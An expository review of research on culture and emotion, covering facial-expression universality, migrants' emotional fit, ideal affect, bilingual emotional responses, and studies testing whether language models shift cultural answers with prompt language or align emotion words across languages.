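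The conclusion of Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021) sounds much more favourable to universality. *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* covers 6 million online videos from 144 countries. English-speaking raters in India had labelled the expressions in a set of clips, and the researchers trained a neural network to predict those labels from faces. They applied the network to the 6 million videos and used other programs to identify each video's context, such as a wedding or a sporting competition, from the images or from the title and description. Each expression went with particular contexts, and these associations were about 70 percent the same across 12 world regions.

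The network recognises faces that those raters would call "awe" or "triumph". These labels don't create the similarity between regions, since renaming the "awe" expression "number 3" would leave the 70 percent unchanged. But they also provide no evidence about what the people in the videos felt, or what others nearby would have called it. If raters could see any of the surroundings in the training clips, the network might have learned to associate expressions with their usual settings, which would exaggerate the agreement.

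The network would also treat two expressions as the same if the raters had overlooked the difference between them. The 16 expressions did not include fear, so the study does not test the Trobriand finding directly. People who post videos online may also have learned from each other which expressions to make at a wedding or after a goal, a problem Ekman had gone to New Guinea to avoid.

The 2019 and 2021 conclusions are compatible, because the 70 percent figure measures how similar the pattern of associations is across regions, not how strong the associations are. In the invented example, scowling could be three times as common in anger in every country, and a scowl would still be a poor guide to any one person's feelings. Hume AI, which Cowen founded, likewise holds that many expressions have broadly shared meanings but that cultures differ in how intensely or openly people show feelings.

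### Common ground

Both sides reject the extreme positions. Russell, in *Facial expressions of emotion*, described the agreement as "Minimal Universality", which means at least that people everywhere can infer something about others from their faces. He put the amount of universality at more than 0 and less than 100 percent. Ekman disliked this way of putting it because he thought some aspects of expression were universal and others not. He accepted that cultures differ in their display rules, emotion words and the particular events that provoke an emotion. Barrett and colleagues quote two supporters of basic emotion theory, Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro, who deny any "one-to-one correspondence" between a set of facial movements and every experience of an emotion.

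Researchers still disagree about why expressions vary. Basic emotion theorists usually hold that each emotion has a typical facial expression, which display rules and self-control can modify. Barrett and colleagues describe a rival view in which the variation is part of the emotion, since a smile may serve an angry person better than a scowl in some situations.

Even if researchers settled whether people across cultures recognise the same emotions in faces, they would not know whether those people share emotion concepts, because an expression is only one part of what someone knows about an emotion. A Trobriander and a Spaniard might agree about what makes people angry, how anger feels and what angry people do next, but expect anger to look different on the face. Their concepts of anger would still be largely the same. Conversely, Russians and Americans might smile in the same way at weddings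 even though the Russian word *sčast'e* means something rarer and more intense than "happiness".

Most of these studies also depend on emotion words having equivalents in other languages. If Himba participants use *okutira* for a wider range of states than English speakers use "fear", the two groups are not choosing faces for the same concept. Using stories instead of emotion words avoids some of this problem, but matching a story to a face does not show which other stories a person would group with it. A blushing face with lowered eyes could fit every use of *pukkŭrŏpta*, whether Korean speakers have one concept for the word or two.

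## Emotional fit between people and their culture

Face studies test how people read other people's emotions. Cultural psychologists also ask people what they feel in everyday situations, how they would like to feel, and whether their feelings change when they move to another country. Two leading researchers in this field are Batja Mesquita, a Dutch psychologist at Leuven in Belgium, and Jeanne Tsai of Stanford University.

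### Emotions inside people and between them

*Between Us* (Mesquita, 2022) contrasts two views of emotion, "Mine" and "Ours". On the "Mine" view, an emotion is a state inside a person. A woman who smiles through a family dinner while seething at her brother is angry, and her smile hides it. On the "Ours" view, an emotion is something that happens between people. When an Ifaluk chief is *song*, for example, the most important thing is that the offender hears about it and behaves better.

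Mesquita associates the first view with Western societies and the second with much of the rest of the world. In the 2022 Publishers Weekly interview *Learning How to Feel*, she suggests that Westerners look inside themselves because their societies give them fewer rules to follow, so they have to work out what they want.

Mesquita gave a more personal example in September 2026, when Naudet (2026) interviewed her and Tsai in *Do Our Emotions Have a Culture?*. After moving to the United States, she noticed that Americans constantly praised and thanked her, which made her uneasy. She came to think Americans try to make each other feel special, while the Dutch assume nobody is more special than anyone else. Praise therefore embarrasses a Dutch person, who has no customary way to answer it.

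But American praise is also an act between people, even though it aims to make someone feel good inside. People outside the West do not ignore inner feelings either. Uchida, Townsend and colleagues (2009) cite research showing that Japanese media describe athletes' emotions more often than American media do, and that Japanese picture books often emphasise how the characters feel. Both aspects of emotion probably occur everywhere. Mesquita accepts at least half of this, since she told Publishers Weekly that what Westerners learn to feel depends just as much on their surroundings. Her contrast is more convincing as a claim about which aspect people pay attention to than as a claim that there are two kinds of emotion.

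The book also draws on vocabulary, and Krishnan's (2022) sceptical review, *How Universal Are Our Emotions*, repeats some of its examples. Japanese *haji* covers shame and embarrassment, the Bedouin word *hasham* also covers shyness and respectability, and Ilongot *bētang* adds awe and obedience. These words don't show whether speakers have one broad concept or several, and neither does *pukkŭrŏpta*. Reports of what people feel on particular occasions are better evidence.

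### Engaging emotions and ideal affect

Kitayama, Mesquita and Karasawa (2006) distinguished socially engaging emotions, such as friendly feelings and guilt, from socially disengaging ones, such as pride and anger. Engaging emotions draw a person towards others, and disengaging emotions set the person apart. According to *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory*, Japanese and American participants recalled their most emotional episode each day for 14 days and rated how strongly they had felt 27 emotions during it. The Japanese reported engaging emotions more strongly than disengaging ones, and the Americans did the reverse. Japanese people who reported more engaging emotions tended to be happier, as did Americans who reported more disengaging ones.

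Some earlier studies found that Japanese participants report less intense emotions overall. That can't explain this result, which comes from comparing two kinds of emotion within each group.

Tsai studies ideal affect, the feelings people would like to have, as distinct from actual affect, the feelings they do have. Introducing the 2026 interview, Naudet summarises Tsai's view that cultures differ in how people want to feel as well as in how they do feel. In 2006, Tsai and her colleagues proposed that culture affects ideal affect more than actual affect. They expected Americans to value excitement because it helps people act on their surroundings, and East Asians to value calm because it helps people adjust to theirs.

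*A Meta-Analytic Review of Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 124 datasets covering 31,034 people, about two-thirds of whom were European Americans, East Asian Americans or East Asians. Participants rated how much they felt various states in a typical week and how much they would ideally like to feel them. The table compares European Americans with East Asians. Each number is an effect size, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

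| States | How people want to feel | How people feel |
|---|---|---|
| excited, enthusiastic, elated | European Americans higher, 0.32 | no clear difference, 0.08 |
| calm, peaceful, relaxed | European Americans higher, 0.15 | East Asians higher, 0.08 |
| dull, sleepy, sluggish | East Asians higher, 0.51 | East Asians higher, 0.18 |
| hostile, nervous, fearful | East Asians higher, 0.22 | no clear difference, 0.04 |

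The differences are larger for ideal affect, as Tsai predicted, but still modest. With an effect size of 0.32, a randomly chosen European American would value excitement more than a randomly chosen East Asian about 59 percent of the time. The largest difference is in states that hardly anyone wants, which East Asians reject less strongly than European Americans do.

The result for calm is the opposite of the original prediction. European Americans' desire for calm rose by about 0.009 points a year on a five-point scale, or nearly 0.2 points over two decades. Tsai and colleagues mention financial crises, political polarisation and social media as possible reasons. If they are right, ideal affect can change within a generation.

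"East Asian" is also a broad category. South Koreans valued excitement more than Japanese people did, with an effect size of 0.85, more than twice the difference between European Americans and East Asians. A study that sampled only South Koreans might therefore have found hardly any difference from European Americans.

Tsai and colleagues adjusted each person's ratings for their own average and spread, so a habit of choosing the middle of the scale can't easily explain these results. The small differences in actual affect are consistent with Kitayama and colleagues' findings, because two people can be equally excited and equally calm over a week even if one feels mostly pride when things go well and the other mostly closeness to friends.

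### How researchers compute emotional fit

*Feeling right is feeling good* describes an American student and a Belgian student who both receive applause. Both feel pride above all, but the Belgian also feels embarrassed, much as Mesquita did when Americans praised her. Because measuring only pride would miss this difference, Mesquita and her colleagues measure emotional fit, which is how closely a person's whole pattern of emotions matches the average pattern of a group.

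To measure emotional fit, researchers ask each person to recall a recent occasion of a certain type, such as one at work when they felt good about themselves. The person then rates how strongly they felt each emotion on a list, from 1 to 7. The researchers average a group's ratings and correlate the person's ratings with that average. If the person belongs to the group, the researchers leave that person's ratings out of the average. *Cultural fit in emotion versus language* explains that including them would inflate the fit.

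Suppose that Elif and Deniz have both moved from Turkey to Belgium. All the numbers here are invented.

| Emotion | Belgian average | Turkish average | Elif | Deniz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| proud | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| strong | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| close to others | 4 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| indebted | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| ashamed | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Every column has a mean of 4. After subtracting 4, the Belgian pattern is 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 and Elif's is 1, −1, 2, 0, −2. Her fit with the Belgian average is

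(2×1 + 1×(−1) + 0×2 + (−1)×0 + (−2)×(−2)) / √(10 × 10) = 5/10 = 0.5

The same calculation gives her a fit of 0.9 with the Turkish average. Deniz has a fit of about 0.77 with both, so fitting one culture fairly well doesn't rule out fitting another. If Elif had rated every emotion one point lower, her fit would be the same, because the correlation depends on the pattern of the ratings, not their overall intensity.

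### Korean and Turkish migrants

De Leersnyder, Mesquita and Kim (2011) used this method in *Where Do My Emotions Belong?* with 47 people of Korean descent in California and 144 people of Turkish descent in Belgium. Participants rated 20 emotions. In each study, the researchers dropped three emotion words that seemed to differ in meaning between the groups, including "embarrassed" in the Belgian study.

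| | Average fit with the majority pattern |
|---|---|
| European Americans | 0.64 |
| Korean Americans born in the US | 0.70 |
| Korean immigrants | 0.50 |
| Belgians | 0.61 |
| Turkish Belgians born in Belgium | 0.57 |
| Turkish immigrants | 0.53 |

In both countries, immigrants had lower fit than the majority. But majority members did not fit their own group's average especially well either, and fit varied far more by type of situation than by group. Across all the groups in the American study, fit averaged 0.78 in pleasant situations and 0.39 in unpleasant ones.

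Migrants who had spent more of their lives in the new country had a higher fit. Among the Korean participants in the United States, this explained a further 13.5 percent of the variation in fit after the researchers accounted for education and the type of situation. Among the Turkish participants, it explained only 1.7 percent. The Korean sample was small, so the true effect in that group may be smaller.

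Wanting to adopt the new country's values and customs did not predict emotional fit in either study. A second-generation migrant can have typical American emotions while feeling little attachment to American customs, and the reverse can be true of a recent arrival. Koreans who had more contact with European Americans had a higher fit, but among the Turkish participants the evidence for this was weak and limited to unpleasant situations.

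Later studies have looked at more generations. In *Emotional Acculturation*, Kim and Mesquita (2025) use the term for changes in emotional patterns that result from contact with another culture. They estimate that it takes two to three generations for the emotional patterns of the average person of migrant descent to become indistinguishable from the majority's. The Korean Americans born in the US seem to have reached this point sooner, but there were only about 13 of them.

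Migrants don't necessarily lose their old emotional patterns as they gain new ones. *My Emotions Belong here and There* (De Leersnyder, Kim and Mesquita, 2020) measured fit with the heritage culture by comparing Korean Americans with Koreans in Korea, and Turkish Belgians with Turks in Turkey. In another study, Turkish Belgian pupils with more friends from the majority group fitted the majority pattern better and the minority pattern no worse.

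### Contact and well-being

A study that measures people only once can't show whether contact changes emotions or whether people who already fit make friends more easily. Kim and Mesquita describe a three-year study of more than 5,000 Belgian middle-school pupils that found evidence for both. Minority pupils who reported more contact with the majority had higher fit one and two years later, and those who fitted better at the start later had more contact. The number of majority friends also predicted fit, especially when the majority pupil named the friendship too.

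The majority may change as well. In the first year of the study, majority pupils with minority friends tended to fit the pattern of their minority classmates if those classmates resembled each other. Since this result comes from a single year, it doesn't show whether the friendships or the fit came first.

People whose emotions fit their own culture's typical pattern tend to report higher self-esteem and better relationships, and *Feeling ‘Right’ When You Feel Accepted* also links fit to fewer physical symptoms. These correlations could arise because the typical pattern in a pleasant situation consists mostly of pleasant emotions. Someone with depression who feels little pride and much shame after a success would fit poorly in almost any country. Stronger evidence that fitting in makes people feel better would be a finding that fit with one's own culture predicts well-being better than fit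 with a foreign one does.

The evidence for minorities is more limited. Kim and Mesquita cite studies in which fitting the majority's emotional pattern was harmful in some situations, because the pattern in those situations included fewer pleasant emotions or fewer emotions that support relationships. This suggests that the benefit of fitting in depends partly on which emotions the pattern contains.

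### Different emotions, reports or situations

The rise in fit could mean that migrants come to respond differently to the same events, that they report their emotions differently, or that they encounter different situations.

De Leersnyder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that participants described different situations. Their instructions specified whether the situation was pleasant, whether it concerned the self or a relationship, and whether it happened in the family or at work or school. But "felt good about yourself at work" could mean a promotion for one person and helping a colleague for another. Boiger et al. (2013) argue that cultures differ in the emotional situations people often encounter. They quote a Japanese woman who wrote online that Japanese people find it shameful to get help, which is partly why they often say "sorry" where an English speaker would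 say "thank you". A migrant who leaves Japan may feel less shame simply because accepting help no longer calls for an apology.

If different situations explained the whole effect, Ekman could easily accept it, because migration would change how often people have each emotion but not the emotions themselves. Mesquita could reply that a culture creates emotions partly by arranging situations.

A better test is to compare people's responses to the same event. In *A Socio-cultural ‘Fit’ Perspective on Emotions*, De Leersnyder describes a Turkish Belgian friend, Ayşe, whose boss broke a promise to give her whole team permanent contracts. Her Belgian teammates were angry and thought they should confront him, but Ayşe did not share this pattern of feelings. This is only one anecdote, and the same broken promise may be a different situation for someone who expects more trouble finding another job.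 Still, researchers could study many such events.

Changes in how participants report their emotions are also hard to rule out. Deliberate imitation is unlikely, because participants can't easily copy an average they have never seen, and their attitudes to the new country's customs did not predict their fit. But they may have learned how people around them usually describe a success or a quarrel. Translation may matter too, since "ashamed" could get higher ratings when translated as the broad word *pukkŭrŏpta* than as the narrower *suchi'sŭrŏpta*. If recent arrivals answered in Korean and people born in the US answered in English, some of the difference in fit may come from the words.

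The three-year study makes it more likely that contact has some effect, but it doesn't show which of these things changes. A pupil who makes a Belgian friend encounters new situations and learns new ways of talking about feelings at the same time.

Emotional fit can shift between situations too quickly for slow, permanent change to explain it. Turkish Belgian adults fit the Belgian pattern better at work and the Turkish pattern better at home. In a diary study, Turkish Belgian pupils fitted the majority pattern better when they were with a majority partner or speaking Dutch. Researchers could have such pupils watch the same film with a Belgian or a Turkish partner, in Dutch or in Turkish, and measure their bodily reactions as well as their emotion ratings. If only the ratings changed with the language, the difference would probably lie in how the pupils described their feelings.

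## Emotion in a second language, and whether models switch cultural frames

Psychologists have measured how bilinguals' bodies react in each of their languages, though mostly with single words and short phrases. In *Taboo words and reprimands elicit greater autonomic reactivity in a first language*, Harris, Ayçiçeği and Gleason (2003) asked 32 people who spoke Turkish first and English second to rate how pleasant words and phrases were. Electrodes on their fingertips recorded skin conductance, a common measure of arousal that rises with sweating. Taboo words and childhood reprimands such as "Shame on you!" produced stronger responses in Turkish than in English.

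*Affective processing in bilingual speakers* (Pavlenko, 2012), a review of this research, reports that the reprimands showed the largest gap. Several participants said afterwards that they could hear Turkish relatives scolding them. *Emotion and lying in a non-native language* (Caldwell-Harris and Ayçiçeği-Dinn, 2009) found the same pattern in 70 students in Turkey who had learned English as a foreign language. But when 45 students read true and false statements aloud, their skin conductance responses were stronger in English. Speaking a foreign language may have made them nervous, which skin conductance can't distinguish from other kinds of arousal.

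*Love and War Across Languages* (2026), a thesis on 36 Dutch–English bilinguals, found that negative words produced a larger brain response than neutral words in both languages, but that the difference was greater in Dutch.

The largest survey is an online questionnaire that the linguists Jean-Marc Dewaele and Aneta Pavlenko ran from 2001 to 2003, with 1,579 respondents who had 75 first languages among them. They rated their first language as the most emotional and each later one as less emotional. Nearly half thought "I love you" carried more weight in their first language. Some said that when they were angry with their partner they switched to a language the partner barely understood, because it felt natural. The respondents were volunteers, 71 percent were women, and 79 percent worked or studied in fields related to language, so the percentages may not apply to bilinguals in general. Self-reports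 also can't show whether a language arouses people more or they just believe it does.

### Three explanations

Purpuri, Mulatti and colleagues conclude in *Inside the kaleidoscope* that bicultural bilinguals do feel different when they switch languages. The difference could come from how they learned the languages, from separate emotion concepts for each language, or from cues that remind them of a cultural role.

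Children usually first hear a reprimand from an angry parent, whereas a student may meet its English translation in a textbook. If this is why the first language feels more emotional, the gap should shrink when people learn both languages early. Consistent with this, Pavlenko describes a 2004 study in which Spanish–English bilinguals who started English at about eight responded more strongly to reprimands in Spanish than in English, but those who started at about four did not. People in the survey also found a language more emotional if they had learned it outside the classroom.

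Under this explanation, a later language can even arouse people more than their first. In a study of 64 Mandarin–English bilinguals, English endearments produced a stronger skin response than Mandarin ones, although late learners of English rated Mandarin as more emotional. The participants may have heard few endearments from their parents and many from English-speaking friends.

A bilingual might instead have a separate concept for each language's word. A Korean–English speaker could respond differently to *pukkŭrŏpta* and "ashamed" because the words cover different situations. If so, the difference should be largest for words without close equivalents, whatever age the person learned them. But separate concepts can't explain the results in *Hearing emotion in two languages*, which tested native Cantonese speakers on emotional words that Cantonese and Mandarin share but pronounce differently.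 The speakers' pupils responded more strongly to the Cantonese pronunciation, especially for taboo words. The concepts were presumably the same, so the sound of the first language seems to have mattered.

Separate concepts may matter more when people interpret a whole situation. Panayiotou (2004), in *Switching codes, switching code*, compared bilinguals' emotional responses to one story in English and in Greek, and treated switching languages as also switching social codes. Using one story avoids a weakness of the research on emotional fit, in which migrants and non-migrants may have recalled different kinds of events. But a listener might react differently in Greek because of a concept tied to a Greek word, or because Greek reminds them of how people in Greek-speaking families treat each other.

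Psychologists call this effect of reminders cultural frame switching. A language or symbol reminds a bicultural person of one of their cultures, and their judgements or feelings shift towards it. The effect should therefore occur only in people who belong to both cultures. *Language and personality*, a post on the blog Language Log, discusses a study of Hispanic-American women in Milwaukee that fits this prediction. Only the bicultural women described themselves differently in their two languages, for example in how self-sufficient they were. If language works as a reminder, pictures should have a similar effect even when the language stays the same.

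### Priming with pictures

Ying-yi Hong and colleagues tested cultural frame switching in Hong Kong in studies published in 1997 and 2000. In one experiment, students saw eight pictures of American icons such as Mickey Mouse, eight of Chinese icons such as the Great Wall, or neutral pictures such as clouds. They then looked at a fish swimming ahead of a group and rated, on a 12-point scale, whether the others were chasing it or it was leading them. Earlier research had found that Americans more often explain behaviour by inner motives, such as wanting to lead, and Chinese people by outside pressure. The average rating for leading was 7.22 after American pictures, 6.74 after neutral ones and 6.28 after Chinese ones. The difference between students who saw American pictures and those who saw Chinese ones had an effect size of 0.38.

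In *Are Hong Kongese still bicultural?*, Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales (2025) repeated the experiment six times with a total of 2,671 people, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance. They tested both students and older adults, tried updated pictures, and used materials in English and in Chinese. They did not find the effect in any of the six experiments. The combined effect size was 0.035 in the opposite direction, indistinguishable from zero, and the margin of error makes an effect larger than about 0.06 in the predicted direction unlikely.

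They doubt that the original result was a false positive, because other researchers had since reported similar ones. They think it more likely that Hong Kong has changed and that fewer people there have a strong Chinese identity. But *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did find the effect in 107 Hong Kong students and 272 mainland Chinese students. The effect was absent in 258 mainland adults born before China opened to foreign trade in 1978, as the theory predicts if they had little contact with Western culture.

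Wang and colleagues' result makes it harder to blame social change for the failed replications. But the effect size in Hong Kong was suspiciously large at 1.48, nearly four times the original. Participants who saw cultural icons also had to name the country each picture symbolised, so some may have guessed the purpose of the study. The researchers did not publish an analysis plan in advance. Older people may also respond less to such pictures. The six replications deserve more weight because they were larger and planned in advance. The evidence that a few pictures can switch a bicultural person's way of thinking is currently weak.

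These experiments also measured explanations of a fish's behaviour, not emotions, so even a reliable effect would not show that cultural cues change what people feel. Bilinguals' bodily responses to words are better evidence about their emotions, and how people learned their languages explains most of those responses.

### What a model would have to show

A language model has no skin to sweat and no childhood memories of being scolded, so the best-supported explanation for people does not transfer to it directly. However, a prompt in Chinese could still act as a cue. In the training text, Chinese sentences about an ideal life come mostly from Chinese speakers, so a model might predict different feelings after a Chinese prompt than after an English one. To resemble cultural frame switching in people, the differences would have to meet three conditions:

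- They are stable, so that they reappear when researchers repeat or reword the question, or use a related task.
- They go in the direction found in people.
- They are larger than changes of wording produce by themselves, for example because a translated answer option sounds stronger or because the model writes longer answers in English.

The condition about direction is hard to apply because researchers usually take the expected direction from comparisons between countries, such as the United States and China. Those comparisons show how preferences differ between people brought up in different places, but one bilingual person's answers may not change in the same way between languages. If pictures of Mickey Mouse and the Great Wall don't reliably shift people's answers, a model that fails a similar test may not differ from people.

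### The "Machine Culture" study

In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in English and Chinese. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, for text and image interpretation. For drawing, they used the same companies' image generators, DALL-E 3 and iRAG-1.0. Four tasks concerned styles of thinking and four concerned emotion. They ran each task 100 times for every combination of model and language, which gave 3,200 results.

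One task measured ideal affect, the feelings people would like to have. The researchers asked each text model to imagine being a person and rate how often it would ideally feel each of 39 states, with 5 as the highest rating. In another task, the models described their ideal state in their own words, and two other language models counted the words for excited and calm feelings. The table gives averages across GPT-4o and ERNIE.

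| | English prompts | Chinese prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal rating for excited, pleasant states | 4.52 | 4.12 |
| Ideal rating for calm, pleasant states | 4.93 | 4.72 |
| Words for excited states per description | 1.50 | 0.44 |
| Words for calm states per description | 2.83 | 1.90 |

Hu and colleagues expected English prompts to raise ratings for excitement and Chinese prompts to raise ratings for calm. English prompts raised both, with effect sizes of 0.93 for excitement and 0.92 for calm. They concluded that English prompts make the models more emotional in general and do not evoke a Western outlook.

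The same numbers can also be read as closer to the human pattern. The models rated calm above excitement by 0.60 points in Chinese but by only 0.41 in English. Words for excited states made up about 19 percent of the words counted in Chinese and 35 percent in English. So excitement mattered more relative to calm in English than in Chinese. European Americans also valued calm slightly more than East Asians did in Tsai and colleagues' meta-analysis, so the models' higher calm ratings in English are not clearly a reversal of the human pattern.

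This reading has problems too. The calm ratings in English were so close to 5 that they could hardly go higher, which may have artificially narrowed the gap between calm and excitement. And GPT-4o averaged only 0.06 words for excited states per description, so the difference in those words comes almost entirely from ERNIE.

The country where a model was made predicted its ideal affect even less well. The Chinese model, ERNIE, rated excitement at 4.65, compared with 4.00 for GPT-4o, although Americans usually value excitement more than Chinese people do. The image generators' results were closer to what was expected. When asked to draw themselves succeeding at an important goal, the Chinese generator iRAG-1.0 produced 41 calm, pleasant images and the American DALL-E 3 produced only two.

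Hu and colleagues call some of their results "Cultural Reversal" because English prompts produced answers that psychologists associate with East Asia. People in Japan mention more background objects than Americans do when describing an underwater scene, but the models mentioned slightly more in English (10.9) than in Chinese (10.1). In another task, the models chose which two of three things, such as a seagull, the sky and a dog, belong together. East Asians more often pair the seagull with the sky, while Americans more often pair it with the dog. ERNIE's score for the East Asian pairing was 6.78 in English and 5.30 in Chinese.

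Averaged over both models, language made no difference to scores on the sorting task. But GPT-4o's scores, inferred from the averages, were about 7.3 in English and 8.9 in Chinese, a large shift in the direction seen in humans. The two models therefore responded to language in opposite ways. This is good evidence against a general tendency for models to switch cultural frames, but it doesn't show that language has no effect.

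### Does assistant training flatten the differences?

When Hu and colleagues prompted ERNIE in English, its average rating for calm states was exactly 5 in all 100 runs. People's answers always vary, so the researchers argue that ERNIE was responding with a "service persona", a relentlessly positive manner that hides any cultural differences the model learned from text. They attribute this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give the kinds of answers human raters prefer.

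This is plausible, since an assistant has little reason to say it would rather be calm only some of the time. But Hu and colleagues did not test any model before its assistant training, so they can't show that the training removed earlier differences. The rating scale could also have produced the result, because few people would object to feeling peaceful most of the time, and a model that always gave the most likely answer would vary very little. The models still differed by 0.65 points on excitement, an effect size of 1.85, so the training did not make them alike. A direct test would ask one model the same questions before and after its assistant training and check whether the gap between English and Chinese shrinks.

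The study has other limits:

- It tested only two models for text and two for images, and much stronger models have since replaced them.
- It used one wording per task in each language, so it can't separate the effect of language from the effect of a particular phrasing.
- Other models scored the images and free descriptions, and nobody checked a sample of their scores by hand. This does not affect the ideal affect ratings, which GPT-4o and ERNIE gave directly.

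The 100 runs also show only how consistently one model answers one prompt. Because they don't differ the way 100 people with different upbringings would, a very small *p*-value here is weak evidence about whether another model would respond the same way.

Other researchers disagree about whether prompt language has a cultural effect. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lu, Song and Zhang in which models' answers put more weight on relationships when the prompts were in Chinese. They also cite Sun and Wang's critique, *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, and research by Khan and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format shifted models' answers by more than the difference between human cultures. If formatting matters that much, researchers would need to test dozens of wordings in each language before attributing a 0.4-point difference to culture.

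## How emotion words of different languages line up inside language models

A model's answers depend partly on how researchers word the question, so they do not reliably show what it has learned from each language. Other researchers examine the model's internal representations instead. If a model fits Korean words to English concepts, it should represent *taptaphada*, which has no English equivalent, almost exactly as it represents "frustrated", whereas the two representations should differ if it keeps the Korean distinction.

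### Comparing a word's neighbours

The simplest comparisons use word embeddings. *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, 2020) compares the neighbours of words across languages. For "anger", the method lists the closest English words, such as "rage" and "hatred", and checks whether their French translations are about as close to the French word for anger as the English words are to "anger". Like representational similarity analysis, it measures each similarity within one language.

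*Where Meanings Converge and Diverge* (Wang, Qin and Liu, 2026) reports that the 2020 study found better alignment for words for number and quantity than for words for natural kinds and common actions. Number words are an unusually easy case, since "four" comes between "three" and "five" in any language that has all three. *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (Jung, Cohen and Bergen, 2026) cites the same study for the claim that emotion words align less well than words in other domains. Jackson and colleagues' networks also showed less agreement on emotion than on colour.

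In October 2026, Wang and colleagues made a broader comparison of 196 basic concepts in 81 languages, using embeddings from two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R-large. For each language, they tabulated how similar the concepts' embeddings were to one another, then correlated the tables for all 3,240 pairs of languages, a method called representational similarity analysis. The average correlation was about 0.09 in mBERT and 0.07 in XLM-R-large. Both averages are very low, but they were higher than in any of 2,000 random reshufflings of the concepts.

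In both models, languages agreed more on a group of concepts called "socio-cultural" than on nature and motion. That group consists mostly of numerals, colours, times, everyday actions and adjectives such as "wet" and "long". The study has almost no bearing on emotion, because its starting list of 207 concepts contained just one word for an emotion, "fear". Wang and colleagues put "fear" in a group with body parts and kinship, and an alternative grouping moved it to the socio-cultural one.

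The low correlations may also exaggerate how much languages differ. The models received each word without a surrounding sentence, and both models are several years old. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet checked the results against speakers' judgements of similarity.

### Finding words with no partner

A more direct approach is to put the words of two languages in one embedding space and look for words that have no close match in the other language. If the languages have separate embeddings, researchers can first rotate one set onto the other, a method called Procrustes alignment. In the invented two-number embeddings used earlier, "shy" was (1, 0) and *suchupta* was (0, 1). A quarter-turn clockwise moves *suchupta* to (1, 0), the same point as "shy", and also moves *hwanada* onto "angry". It moves *pukkŭrŏpta* to (4, 3), which has a cosine of 0.96 with "ashamed" and 0.8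 with "shy".

With real embeddings, a computer chooses the rotation that brings known translation pairs closest together. When there are few pairs and many dimensions, the rotation can align those pairs well but fail on other words. Jung and colleagues learned rotations from fewer than 200 Korean–English pairs of emotion words. Afterwards, the nearest word in the other language was the correct translation for about 99 percent of the words used to learn the rotation, but for only about 17 percent of new words. Without rotation, it was correct for about 42 percent of new words, because the models had already learned both languages in one space.

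Their main aim was to detect lexical gaps automatically:

1. They took adjectives from the EVOKE dataset that speakers accept in both "I am X" and "I feel X". They dropped words with several equivalents in the other language, which rules out *pukkŭrŏpta*. This left 209 Korean adjectives with an English equivalent and 19 without, and 235 English adjectives with a Korean equivalent and 27 without.
2. They put each adjective into "I am X" or the Korean version of that sentence. They then read its embedding from several layers of small models trained only on Korean and English.
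3. They found each word's nearest neighbour in the other language and calculated a scaled similarity score.
4. They trained a classifier to estimate from these scores how likely a word was to be a gap. They tested it on each word in turn after training it on all the others.

The scaling is needed because some words are close to almost everything. The score, called CSLS, corrects for this:

CSLS(x, y) = 2 cos(x, y) − r(x) − r(y)

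Here r(x) is the average cosine between x and its ten nearest words in the other language, and r(y) is the same for y. Suppose that *suchupta* and "shy" have a cosine of 0.6, as do *taptaphada* and "frustrated". If the averages are 0.40 for *suchupta* and 0.45 for "shy", the first pair scores 2 × 0.6 − 0.40 − 0.45 = 0.35. If they are 0.55 for *taptaphada* and 0.60 for "frustrated", the second pair scores only 2 × 0.6 − 0.55 − 0.60 = 0.05. In this invented case, "frustrated" is the nearest English word to *taptaphada*, but only slightly closer than the other nearby words.

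The researchers repeated the comparison in 4,000 embedding spaces, which differed in the model, the layer, the training words and whether the embeddings were rotated or compressed. Gap words tended to have weaker neighbours than other words in 94 percent of the spaces for Korean and 97 percent for English. The classifier's AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen gap word above a randomly chosen non-gap word, was 0.81 for Korean and 0.76 for English. Guessing would give 0.5.

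At a probability threshold of 50 percent, the classifier found 18 of the 19 Korean gaps and 26 of the 27 English ones. It missed the English word "lovesick" and a Korean word with two senses, "enraged" and "in one's glory", only one of which lacks an English equivalent.

The classifier found nearly all the gap words but also flagged many words that weren't gaps. Jung and colleagues describe its precision, the share of flagged words that really are gaps, as "moderate", but their figures imply an upper limit. In Korean, 19 gap words and 209 non-gap words form 19 × 209 = 3,971 pairs, and an AUC of 0.81 means that the classifier ranked about 3,217 of them correctly. Each of the 18 gap words it flagged ranks above every non-gap word it didn't flag. If it had flagged only ten non-gap words, at least 18 × 199 = 3,582 pairs would be in the right order, which is more than the AUC allows. It must have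 flagged at least about 30. The same reasoning gives at least about 50 for English, so at most a little over a third of the flagged words were gaps.

This is acceptable if the classifier only prepares a list for bilinguals to check, as Jung and colleagues recommend. At the Korean rates, a classifier run on 1,000 words with 40 gaps would find about 38 of the gaps and raise at least 140 false alarms. Bilinguals might then check about 180 words instead of 1,000. But calling a flagged word "untranslatable" without checking it would usually be wrong.

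The result suggests that these models don't simply fit Korean emotion words to English ones. If they did, words without an equivalent would be as close to their nearest neighbours as other words are. But words without an equivalent may be rarer in the training text, which would make their embeddings less reliable and could weaken the similarity. The models were also trained only on Korean and English, so the result might not hold for a model trained on a hundred languages with far more English than Korean.

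### Emotion features in English and Chinese

Other studies start from emotion categories and look for them in the activity of larger models. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares English and Chinese in versions of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break down a model's activity into thousands of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable theme.

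The researchers chose 26 emotion categories, including joy, awe, nostalgia and entrapment. For each category in each language, they found up to ten related words using data on which words people associate with each other. They then collected every feature these words activated. They asked whether the features found in both the English and the Chinese collections could predict people's ratings of valence and arousal for more than 11,000 words in each language.

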